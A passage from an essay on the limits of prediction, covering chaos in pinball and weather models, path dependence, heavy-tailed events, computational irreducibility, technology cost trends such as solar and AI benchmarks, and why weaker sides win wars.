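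An error the width of an atom in the ball's position grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit on the next disk into a miss. Someone who knew the position to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after about four bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times better, adds fewer than nine bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics rules out knowing the ball's position and speed much more precisely than that.

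### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

For weather forecasts, the usual answer is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Errors grow faster in newer models. When Vonich and Hakim slightly changed the starting state in GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, the difference between the two forecasts eventually doubled about once a day.

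At that rate, a thousandfold better measurement would add ten days, but in the real atmosphere it would probably add less. Errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Smaller errors therefore take less time to double. Suppose that halving the error once gains a day, halving it again gains half a day, the next halving gains a quarter, and so on. Endless halving would then gain only two days in total. A finite limit of this kind is the strict meaning of the "butterfly effect". Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that a tenfold cut in today's starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

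Machine learning has improved forecasts within this range. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing machine-learning forecasts alongside those from its physics-based model. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the new system's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based model's, and that its rain forecasts stay equally good for half a day to a day longer. For conditions higher in the atmosphere, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning extends the range by about a third of a day.

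*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about ten days, models built for weather are often less accurate than a forecast that just gives the usual conditions for the time of year. Beyond that, a forecaster can say that a warm week is more likely than usual, but not which days will be warm. Errors that grow over time matter less for predicting the climate, because its statistics depend on outside conditions.

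Two recent findings seem to challenge the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to forecast the weather of 2020, then repeatedly adjusted the starting states to bring the forecasts closer to what had happened. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. From the adjusted starts, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little influence on the large patterns.

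Nobody can use this method for a real forecast, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. At least part of the improvement was also specific to GraphCast, and the adjustments may have compensated for that model's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps, in which small errors grew faster. Their explanation is that coarse data let a model learn how small, fast processes affect large weather systems on average, without also learning how those processes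 magnify errors.

The one-hour version also takes its own output as input 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained other networks on a simple set of equations with slow and fast variables. When networks were given only the slow variables, their errors grew slowly even with the shortest steps, which supports the explanation. Someone who wants to predict only the large patterns may therefore do better with a model that leaves out the small ones.

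The same omission makes these models poor evidence of how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and found that they reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly, although the test used only one starting date. A forecast that stays accurate in such a model might not stay accurate in the atmosphere.

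### Early accidents that last

Averaging makes the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses predictable because each toss is independent of the ones before. In an urn experiment devised by the mathematician George Pólya, early results influence later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times.

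The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue, but if it is red, the next draw has a two-thirds chance of being red. The chance of drawing red, red and blue in that order is ½ × ⅔ × ¼, or 1/12. The other two orders with two reds and one blue have the same probability, so the chance of getting two reds in three draws is 3/12, or one quarter. The chances of getting no reds, one red and three reds are also one quarter each.

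The same thing happens with any number of draws. Each sequence of n draws with r reds and b blues has probability r!b!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(r!b!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), so every possible number of reds is equally likely. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and it is as likely to contain 3 red balls as 50 or 97.

The share of red balls still settles down, since one more ball makes little difference to an urn that already holds many. But before the first draw, the value it settles at is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ten heads in a row at the start barely change the forecast for a thousand coin tosses, but if the first ten draws from the urn are all red, we should expect about 918 reds in a thousand draws.

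This is *path dependence*, in which early chance events determine which of several possible outcomes occurs. The forecast improves once those events have happened, so someone who only counts the balls late in the process will predict the outcome much better than someone who understands the urn perfectly but forecasts at the start. If 7 of the first 10 balls in the urn are red, the final share of red has a 95% chance of falling between about 40% and 93%. With 70 red balls out of 100, the range is 61% to 79%, and with 700 out of 1,000 it is 67% to 73%.

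### Competing technologies and the keyboard

The economist Brian Arthur studied a similar process in a 1989 article on competing technologies. In his model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what others use. For example, repairs and trained staff are easier to get.

Suppose each customer's preference is worth slightly less to them than ten extra users. At first, everyone buys what they prefer, so the lead moves up or down by one with each customer, as in a series of coin tosses. Once either technology is ten users ahead, every later customer chooses it, including those who prefer the other one. The lead reaches ten after an average of 100 customers. A forecaster who knows all this can be sure that one technology will take over the market, but has only an even chance of predicting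 which one.

If 51% of customers prefer A, it wins only 60% of the time, the same chance as a favourite who wins 51% of points in a contest to lead by ten. Arthur contrasted this with markets in which other people's choices don't matter, where A's share settles at the share of customers who prefer it. Shares are also predictable if popularity makes a technology less attractive, perhaps because it becomes expensive, since an early lead then shrinks.

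The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became the standard through early accidents and remained so even after a better layout was available. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented the rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the faster typing soon repaid the cost of retraining.

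Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy had compared the two groups of typists unfairly and that Dvorak himself had apparently been involved in the tests. A 1956 US government test found that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout wasn't worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had faced many rivals early on, some of them in public typing contests.

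Their evidence seriously weakens the claim that QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak's layout, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted QWERTY's success. If several layouts were about equally good, a forecaster could learn little about which would win by comparing their quality, and accidents may have mattered more. We have only one history of the keyboard, so we can't count how often QWERTY would win. The Music Lab experiment later made a similar count possible for pop songs by running several copies of a market at once.

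### One event that outweighs the rest

Averaging can also fail when events are independent, if the largest are big enough relative to the total. The tallest of 1,000 adults accounts for little more than a thousandth of their combined height. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, however, very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and one of them can make up much of the total.

Earthquakes, for example, become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, but each one releases about 32 times as much energy. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 therefore release about three times as much energy in total as those of magnitude 7 to 8. The magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960 released about as much energy as 180 earthquakes of magnitude 8.

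In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance that an event is larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large. The smaller α is, the more the largest events matter.

- If α is more than 2, averaging works as it does for coins, and four times as many events halve the typical error in the average.
- If α is between 1 and 2, the average does settle, but slowly. With α = 1.25, halving the error takes about 32 times as many events.
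- If α is 1 or less, the average never settles, because a still larger event eventually comes along and changes it.

The figures for earthquakes give an α of about two-thirds. If the pattern continued without limit, the total energy of a long series of earthquakes would be, on average, only about three times the energy of the largest one, however long the series. Faults have a finite size, so there must be a largest possible earthquake and a true long-run average, but a forecaster might need many centuries of records to estimate that average. Most short records contain no earthquake like Chile's, so forecasts based on them will usually be too low. The few short records that do include such an earthquake will give forecasts that are far too high.

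A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting something else, such as the number of major earthquakes. About 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more occur in a typical year, and this number is fairly stable because each earthquake counts once, whatever its size. The forecast is useful to someone who wants to know how often to expect a major earthquake, but much less useful to an insurer, whose losses may depend mostly on whether one of the 16 strikes a large city.

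### Processes with no shortcut

Even with perfect measurements and no randomness, a forecaster may be unable to predict the outcome ahead of time. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all of them. He suggested that such processes explain why so much of nature is hard to predict.

His main examples are very simple systems made of a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule must give a new value for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some soon produce a fixed or repeating pattern, while others produce patterns that look random. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer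 can if the first row is set up in the right way.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a forecaster could still predict a less detailed description of these patterns. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a rule that described how the blocks changed. For rule 146, which produces a pattern that looks random, they used blocks of three cells and wrote 1 for a block of three 1s and 0 for any other block. These blocks follow a very simple rule. A block is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 three steps earlier.

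A block will be solid after 300 steps only if it and the 100 blocks on either side were all solid at the start. The forecaster can therefore determine whether the block will be solid by checking those 603 cells, without working through the steps. This check doesn't predict the complicated pattern that fills the rest of the row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found less detailed descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16 have none or whether their computers were too slow to find them. The less detailed descriptions aren't always easy to predict either, since some complicated rules turned into other complicated rules.

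*Prediction* (2010) says its result makes rule 110 "relatively simple and predictable", which is an overstatement. The paper correctly predicts that the sequence 01010 will never appear after the first row, but this tells us almost nothing about what rule 110 will do. The paper also notes that one can combine rule 110 with a simple rule by giving each cell a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows the simple rule. The digits are then easy to predict even though the whole system has no shortcut.

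Broad questions can also be hard to answer. "Will this computation ever finish?" has only two possible answers, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer it correctly for every program. Since rule 110 can run any program, there are also yes-or-no questions about its future that no general method can answer. A forecaster therefore needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the missing details, and Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search for such outcomes one rule at a time.

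### Can steering defeat chaos?

Someone who cannot predict a chaotic system may still be able to control it. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how in 1990. Because a chaotic system magnifies small disturbances, a small, well-timed correction can have a large effect.

Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 3.9 × x × (1 − x) produces a chaotic sequence, in which a tiny error in the first number soon makes the forecast worthless. The rule leaves x unchanged at about 0.744, so in theory x could stay there forever, but any small deviation from that value grows by a factor of about 1.9 at each step.

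Now suppose a controller can change the 3.9 by up to 0.1 in either direction. This is too little to move x to any chosen value at will, but x wanders over most of its range. The controller can therefore wait until x comes within about 0.01 of 0.744, then adjust the 3.9 just enough to bring the next value back to 0.744. After that, tiny adjustments keep it there. We can then predict that x will be about 0.744 after 1,000 steps, which would be impossible without control.

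The controller has to check x often enough. Suppose random disturbances of up to 0.001 push x off course at each step. If the controller checks every third step, x can be at most about 0.0065 off course, and a small adjustment can still bring it back. If it checks every fourth step, x can be about 0.013 off course, which is too far for a small adjustment to correct. A slow response has the same effect, because the deviation keeps growing while the controller computes its adjustment. A controller ten times as strong could wait only three or four more steps between checks, since each step nearly doubles the deviation.

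Engineers have met these conditions in some real systems. NASA's ISEE-3 spacecraft was moving through a region where the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes a small change in speed grow into a large change of course. Its controllers used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send it to a comet in 1985. They could measure its position accurately and had days or weeks to plan each correction.

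Controlling the weather in this way would be much harder. The controllers would have to observe small features over the whole globe and act before the effects of those features spread. They would need enough force to overcome the errors they had missed, and they would also have to forecast what each intervention would do.

In pinball, the player can't touch the ball while it bounces between the disks, so even perfect knowledge of its position wouldn't help. Heninger notes that professional players avoid those parts of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Replying to *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong, a reader wrote that control usually looks like this, since only a fool enters a situation that demands genius when they could avoid it.

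Heninger used pinball to argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments would also show that people can't carry out plans. The objection is partly right, because Heninger's limit applies to predicting the bounces, and a professional can score well without predicting them. But a player who has to send the ball between the disks can't avoid predicting the bounces, and neither can a forecaster asked where the ball will go after its twentieth bounce.

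## Does the reasoning hold for technology?

Thousands of firms and laboratories work on overlapping technological problems, and nobody steers the overall process the way a pinball player steers the ball. Breakthroughs often surprise even the people who make them. Yet some forecasts about technology have been very accurate, mostly those about how fast an existing product will get cheaper. Forecasts that something will one day exist have a more mixed record, and forecasts of the date, the inventor or the design are usually the least reliable.

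### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found that many other products get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, and they call this wider pattern *Moore's law* too. If a product costs p₀ today and μ is the yearly rate of change, its cost after t years is

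p₀e^(μt).

When the cost is falling, μ is negative. If μ is −0.1, the cost halves about every seven years.

*Wright's law*, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, instead of time. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost falls by a constant percentage. Suppose that percentage is 20%. If production doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 10.6% a year, and Moore's law with that yearly rate gives the same predictions. The predictions differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If doubling starts to take four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of about 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

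Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies and found it about as accurate as Moore's law. Production of most of them had grown so steadily that the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. The Wright's law forecasts also used the actual figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

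Neither law requires knowing what engineers will invent. A forecaster who expects solar panels to be 10% cheaper next year doesn't need to know whether the saving will come from thinner silicon or a faster production line.

### Testing the trend on the past

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how reliable such trends are. They gathered cost records for 66 products, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible date in these records, they took only the previous six years of costs and assumed that the average yearly change would continue. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

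In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost follows a *random walk with drift*. Every year it changes by its usual amount plus a random shock, and nothing later cancels the shock. If K is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has m past yearly changes to learn from, the variance of the forecast's error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate because nothing corrects them. The second comes from error in the forecaster's estimate of the usual yearly change. An average of m noisy changes is typically off by K/√m, and this error repeats in each of the τ years of the forecast, so it adds up to τK/√m.

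For solar panels, K is about 0.15. The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast would then be off. A factor of 2 means the true cost is double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 6 years of data | Typical error with 34 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

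Actual errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks cancel out less than independent shocks would. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the spread of errors matched their model well. At horizons beyond 11 years, however, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast.

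The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 products, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster partway through that record couldn't have known which products to drop. The choice matters because, as Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

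### When waiting makes the forecast worse

Adding games to a chess match makes the winner easier to predict, but a product's cost 20 years from now is much harder to predict than its cost next year. This is because the cost doesn't tend to return to its old trend after a shock, and any mistake about the trend makes the forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks.

Even so, it can become easier to predict which of two technologies will be cheaper, because the expected gap between their prices can grow faster than the uncertainty about it. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that starts at a third of the price of solar panels and on average never improves. If solar gets about 10% cheaper each year, it should catch up after about 11 years, when each is equally likely to be cheaper. If the rival's price doesn't move at all, their model gives solar about a 78% chance of being cheaper after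 20 years, 89% after 30 and 96% after 50.

But the estimated trend may be wrong, just as a chess rating may be, and forecasting further ahead doesn't correct the error. In this model, the chance that solar is cheaper therefore never rises above about 99.7% with 34 years of data, and it stays below 90% with six. Both figures assume that the trend never breaks.

### The record of solar forecasts

Solar power is the best-known case in which simple trends beat detailed models. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections, by nine teams, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or about 23% over the decade, and no projection reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

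The teams called these figures projections rather than forecasts, but they came from the kind of model that informs climate policy. Many such models included a *floor cost*, a minimum price for solar, and actual prices repeatedly fell below these minimums. A forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law came far closer. Solar is a favourable example, though, since people study its forecasts partly because it became so cheap.

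Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios and found that the models now agree much more closely with the trends. About 85% of the scenarios still put solar costs above the trend forecast, apparently because many start from outdated prices.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also found good evidence for a floor in the cost of wind power. They separated the cost of the main equipment from everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm haven't fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. If this continues, the total cost of a wind farm will approach those other costs. They estimate that wind will cost about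 $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually about $35, while solar will cost about $8 in 2050.

The solar figure assumes that costs fall at a steady yearly rate, as in Moore's law. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, slower growth means that costs fall more slowly, and the forecast for solar in 2050 rises to $12–15. The two laws have made similar predictions for decades, so it is hard to tell from past data which one to trust when their predictions differ.

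More elaborate methods don't necessarily help. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues warn in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* that forecasters often fit their models too closely to a few past data points. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found biases in the standard way of fitting S-curves, which describe fast growth that later levels off.

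### Will it be achieved at all?

A trend can't help predict a technology that doesn't exist yet, such as the aeroplane in 1890. But believers in flight could point to birds, which are heavier than air, as proof that no law of nature forbids heavier-than-air flight.

Birds show only that flight is possible. Predicting that people would fly also required believing that they would keep trying and could overcome the differences between a person and a bird. The power a flyer needs grows faster than its weight, so a person can't fly just by strapping on wings and flapping them. The forecast came true once engineers had light petrol engines and used wings for lift and propellers for thrust. Someone who had argued from birds that people would fly with flapping wings would have predicted the outcome correctly but not the design.

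Powered flight also didn't depend on the Wright brothers, because without them someone else would probably have flown within a few years. Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before their first powered flight in December 1903, and Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906.

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. *Progression of the Inevitable* gives as examples the typewriter, logarithms (invented by three mathematicians) and the planet Neptune (its existence predicted by two scientists in the same year). Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on a single inventor, but that nobody can know the invention in advance.

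The sociologist Robert Merton argued similarly in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once enough knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes an essay by Brian Potter saying that Merton found 261 multiple discoveries, including the phenomenon of multiple discovery itself. Kelly (2010) takes the idea furthest, suggesting that if we could replay history, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who extended the list to 1,546 cases and found the inventors almost interchangeable.

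These lists can't show that inventions are inevitable. Suppose that many ideas are within reach in some period and that independent discoverers find them at random, with an average of one discoverer per idea. About 37% of the ideas would then have no discoverer, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more. Historians would see only the ideas that were discovered, and over 40% of those would have more than one discoverer. They might conclude that discovery was inevitable, even though everyone had missed 37% of the ideas.

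Independent discovery seems to be rare across all discoveries. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy concludes that it is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big, but much less so for the rest. His tentative estimates, as reported in *(Roughly) Daily*, are 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within ten years. If that 8% chance stayed the same every decade, a lost invention would have an even chance of reappearing within about 83 years.

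The true chances are probably higher, because scientists usually abandon a problem once someone else publishes the answer, so many discoveries they would have made later go uncounted. Clancy's distinction also helps explain the aeroplane. Many people knew that flight would be important and were working on it, so its invention depended much less on any one of them than an ordinary patented invention depends on its inventor.

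### The inventions that didn't arrive

Nuclear fusion also has a working example in nature, the Sun. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Laboratories have since produced fusion reactions, but no fusion power station sells electricity. The Sun holds its fuel together with its enormous gravity, which engineers cannot copy, so turning the natural example into a useful machine has proved much harder than it was for flight.

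Other technologies work but remain too expensive. Way and colleagues point out that oil companies have used carbon capture commercially for 50 years, and its cost hasn't fallen at all. Nuclear physicists can now turn other metals into gold, as the alchemists hoped, but the process costs far more than the gold is worth. Whether the alchemists were right therefore depends on whether they were predicting only that making gold was possible or also that it would be profitable.

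Anyone who judges such forecasts from memory will overrate them. People remember those who believed in flight because flight arrived, and have forgotten most of the inventors whose machines never worked. A fair test needs a list of forecasts written down before the results were known.

### When, by whom and in which design?

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made such a list in *The Year 2000* (1967), with 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. It includes two-way pocket phones, but also human hibernation for months or years and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In an assessment that Richard Albright published in 2002, a panel of experts judged about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields, which is a poor result for innovations considered very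 likely. Computing had the advantage of Moore's law, and many of the predicted devices needed only cheaper and smaller electronics.

A single forecaster's list of predictions is harder to judge, because the forecaster often grades it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked volunteers to check the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers found the predictions surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

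It is particularly hard to predict when a technology will arrive, even for the people developing it. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. About ten weeks before that flight, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop.

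Predicted dates for human-level AI are no better. Armstrong and colleagues found them widely scattered, with no sign of converging and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. Credentials didn't help with broader predictions either. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field of AI, seemed at the time to be the most reliable judges of how quickly it would progress, but they were very wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's early optimism, was much closer to the truth.

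Predicting the design or the inventor is hard for a different reason. When users benefit from choosing the same product, as with keyboards, early accidents can determine which of several good designs wins. But a cost trend can continue even as the leading producers change. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese panels entered world markets, and another ten times cheaper afterwards.

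They conclude that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the fall measured in dollars, nearly all of which happened while solar was still extremely expensive. They also credit China with a roughly fivefold reduction out of the total 10,000-fold reduction. That is about 17% of the fall on a logarithmic scale, which is the more relevant measure for a trend forecaster because it tracks ratios. China therefore mattered a good deal, but a forecaster in 1990 could have predicted most of the later fall without knowing which country would make the panels.

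### The current case of AI

AI has also improved at a fairly steady rate while the leading model has changed often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests of AI models into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took first place 17 times, or about once every seven weeks. Someone who knew the trend in early 2024 could have predicted the best score in 2026 fairly well, but would have had little chance of naming the model that achieved it.

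That rate comes from past data, so it doesn't show that anyone predicted it. Actual forecasts were less successful. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with unusually good forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. As with solar, the experts seem to have expected a slowdown that didn't happen.

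Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging whether a trend deserves trust by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law does well on this test because it is hard to think of a small change that would have broken it, as long as technological civilisation, and perhaps free markets, survived. They contrast Moore's law with the economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the dates of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict the next one. A different climate or a shortage of coal in Europe could easily have changed those dates.

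The AI trend would probably continue if any one company dropped out, since several others have models nearly as good. But the companies all depend on similar chips and a great deal of investment, so a shortage of either could slow them all at once, much as one flood can destroy every house in a valley. A forecaster also can't use the index to predict what people will do with the models, let alone whether the result will be a catastrophe.

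### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that all such forecasts have a logical limit. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he starts from the claim that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will discover tomorrow, because anyone who could work it out today would already know it. So nobody can predict the future course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

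The argument resembles Vinge's principle about predicting a stronger player's moves, since a scientist who could predict next year's theory in full would already have the theory. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, so showing that we can't predict the content of discoveries doesn't automatically show that we can't predict their effects. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast that certain conditions will lead to certain developments.

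In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses the word *prophecy* for claims to know things that depend on discoveries nobody has made. He points out that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they had no view on how likely either was. He also recalls hearing in the 1970s that the world would soon run out of europium, a rare element that colour televisions needed for their red light. The forecast failed because it assumed that nobody would find another way to make a screen, and manufacturers later replaced picture tubes with other kinds of display.

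One reply to Deutsch is that someone can know general facts about how a process creates knowledge without knowing what it will create, as Kasparov's opponents do. Similarly, a publisher can expect a successful novelist's next book to sell well without knowing the plot. A defender of Deutsch can answer that chess and novel writing are narrow activities with long records, and that novelists do sometimes abandon a book. Our predictions about the result get worse as we know less about how someone works.

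Both sides are right about part of the problem. Solar costs depended on thousands of discoveries that nobody could have described beforehand, but Wright's law still gave a good forecast in 2010. The law worked because there had been decades of similar discoveries, each with a modest effect on the cost. There was no comparable record for a single discovery such as nuclear fission, which could open up a source of energy that no earlier trend included. Deutsch also makes a very broad forecast of his own, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. That would cover a fusion power station, but not when anyone will learn how to build one.

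Forecasters can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a broad enough quantity to predict. An engineer in 1940 who knew everything about radio valves couldn't have described the transistor, which physicists at Bell Labs built in 1947. But a forecaster tracking the cost of a calculation, whatever machine performed it, wouldn't have needed to. According to studies that Farmer and Lafond cite, computers have improved faster than a steady exponential trend over the long run, so a forecaster who extended such a trend would have correctly predicted improvement but underestimated its speed.

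## Does the reasoning hold for wars, lives and whole societies?

Someone can track the cost of a calculation without knowing who will make the next discovery. Strength predicts the winner of a war much less reliably than the winner of a chess game, although both have two opposing sides and one is often far stronger. Individual lives and hit songs are also hard to predict, but in the 1950s demographers forecast the world's population in 2000 to within about 3%.

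### The strong against the weak

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined how often the stronger side wins. He measured each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. By this measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam in 1965.

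Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title covers 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The strong side won 71.5% of them, but its share of wins fell from each half-century to the next.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

A chess player who scores 71.5% is only about 160 rating points stronger than the opponent. In the last period, knowing which side had more people and soldiers predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. With only 43 wars, the strong side's true chance of winning could have been from about 34% to 64%, but even 64% is far below the early nineteenth-century figure.

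Leaders who start wars don't seem to predict the results well either. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. These leaders had better information than most outsiders and strong reasons to forecast correctly.

### Does strategy explain the upsets?

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weak win by refusing to fight the kind of war that suits the strong. He calls a strategy *direct* if it aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and *indirect* if it aims to destroy the enemy's will. For a strong attacker, the direct strategy is to attack the other army and the indirect one is to attack civilians. For a weak defender, the direct strategy is open battle and the indirect one is guerrilla war.

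The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which their approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. The length matters because people who expect a quick victory over a much smaller opponent lose patience when it doesn't come.

The theory explains little of the long decline in the strong side's share of wins, though. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in 1800–1849 to 22.2% after 1950. If the strong side had always won 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of opposite-approach wars, this change would have lowered its share of wins by about six percentage points. Its share fell by 39 points, so strong sides must also have become less likely to win wars of a given kind.

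Some of the fall may come from how Arreguín-Toft counted results. In the 2001 article he treated stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. Only recent wars can still be unfinished, so this rule counts against the strong side mainly in the last period.

His method also uses information that a forecaster wouldn't have had. If a war went through several phases, he classified it by the last one. The South African War of 1899–1902 counts as a war of matching approaches because it ended with Boer guerrillas facing British concentration camps. A forecaster in 1899 would have had to predict both the guerrilla fighting and the camps.

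In the book review *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, Souva (2007) points out that armies don't choose strategies at random. The choice probably depends on terrain, technology, the type of government and the leader, so any of these might be the real reason for a win. In *How the Strong Lose Wars*, Cianciara finds some of the book's definitions confusing and inconsistent, especially that of "barbarism", Arreguín-Toft's term for the strong side's indirect strategy. He also thinks it's unsurprising that a much weaker side would turn to guerrilla warfare. If so, we still need to know why the strong side would choose the wrong response.

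### How war differs from chess

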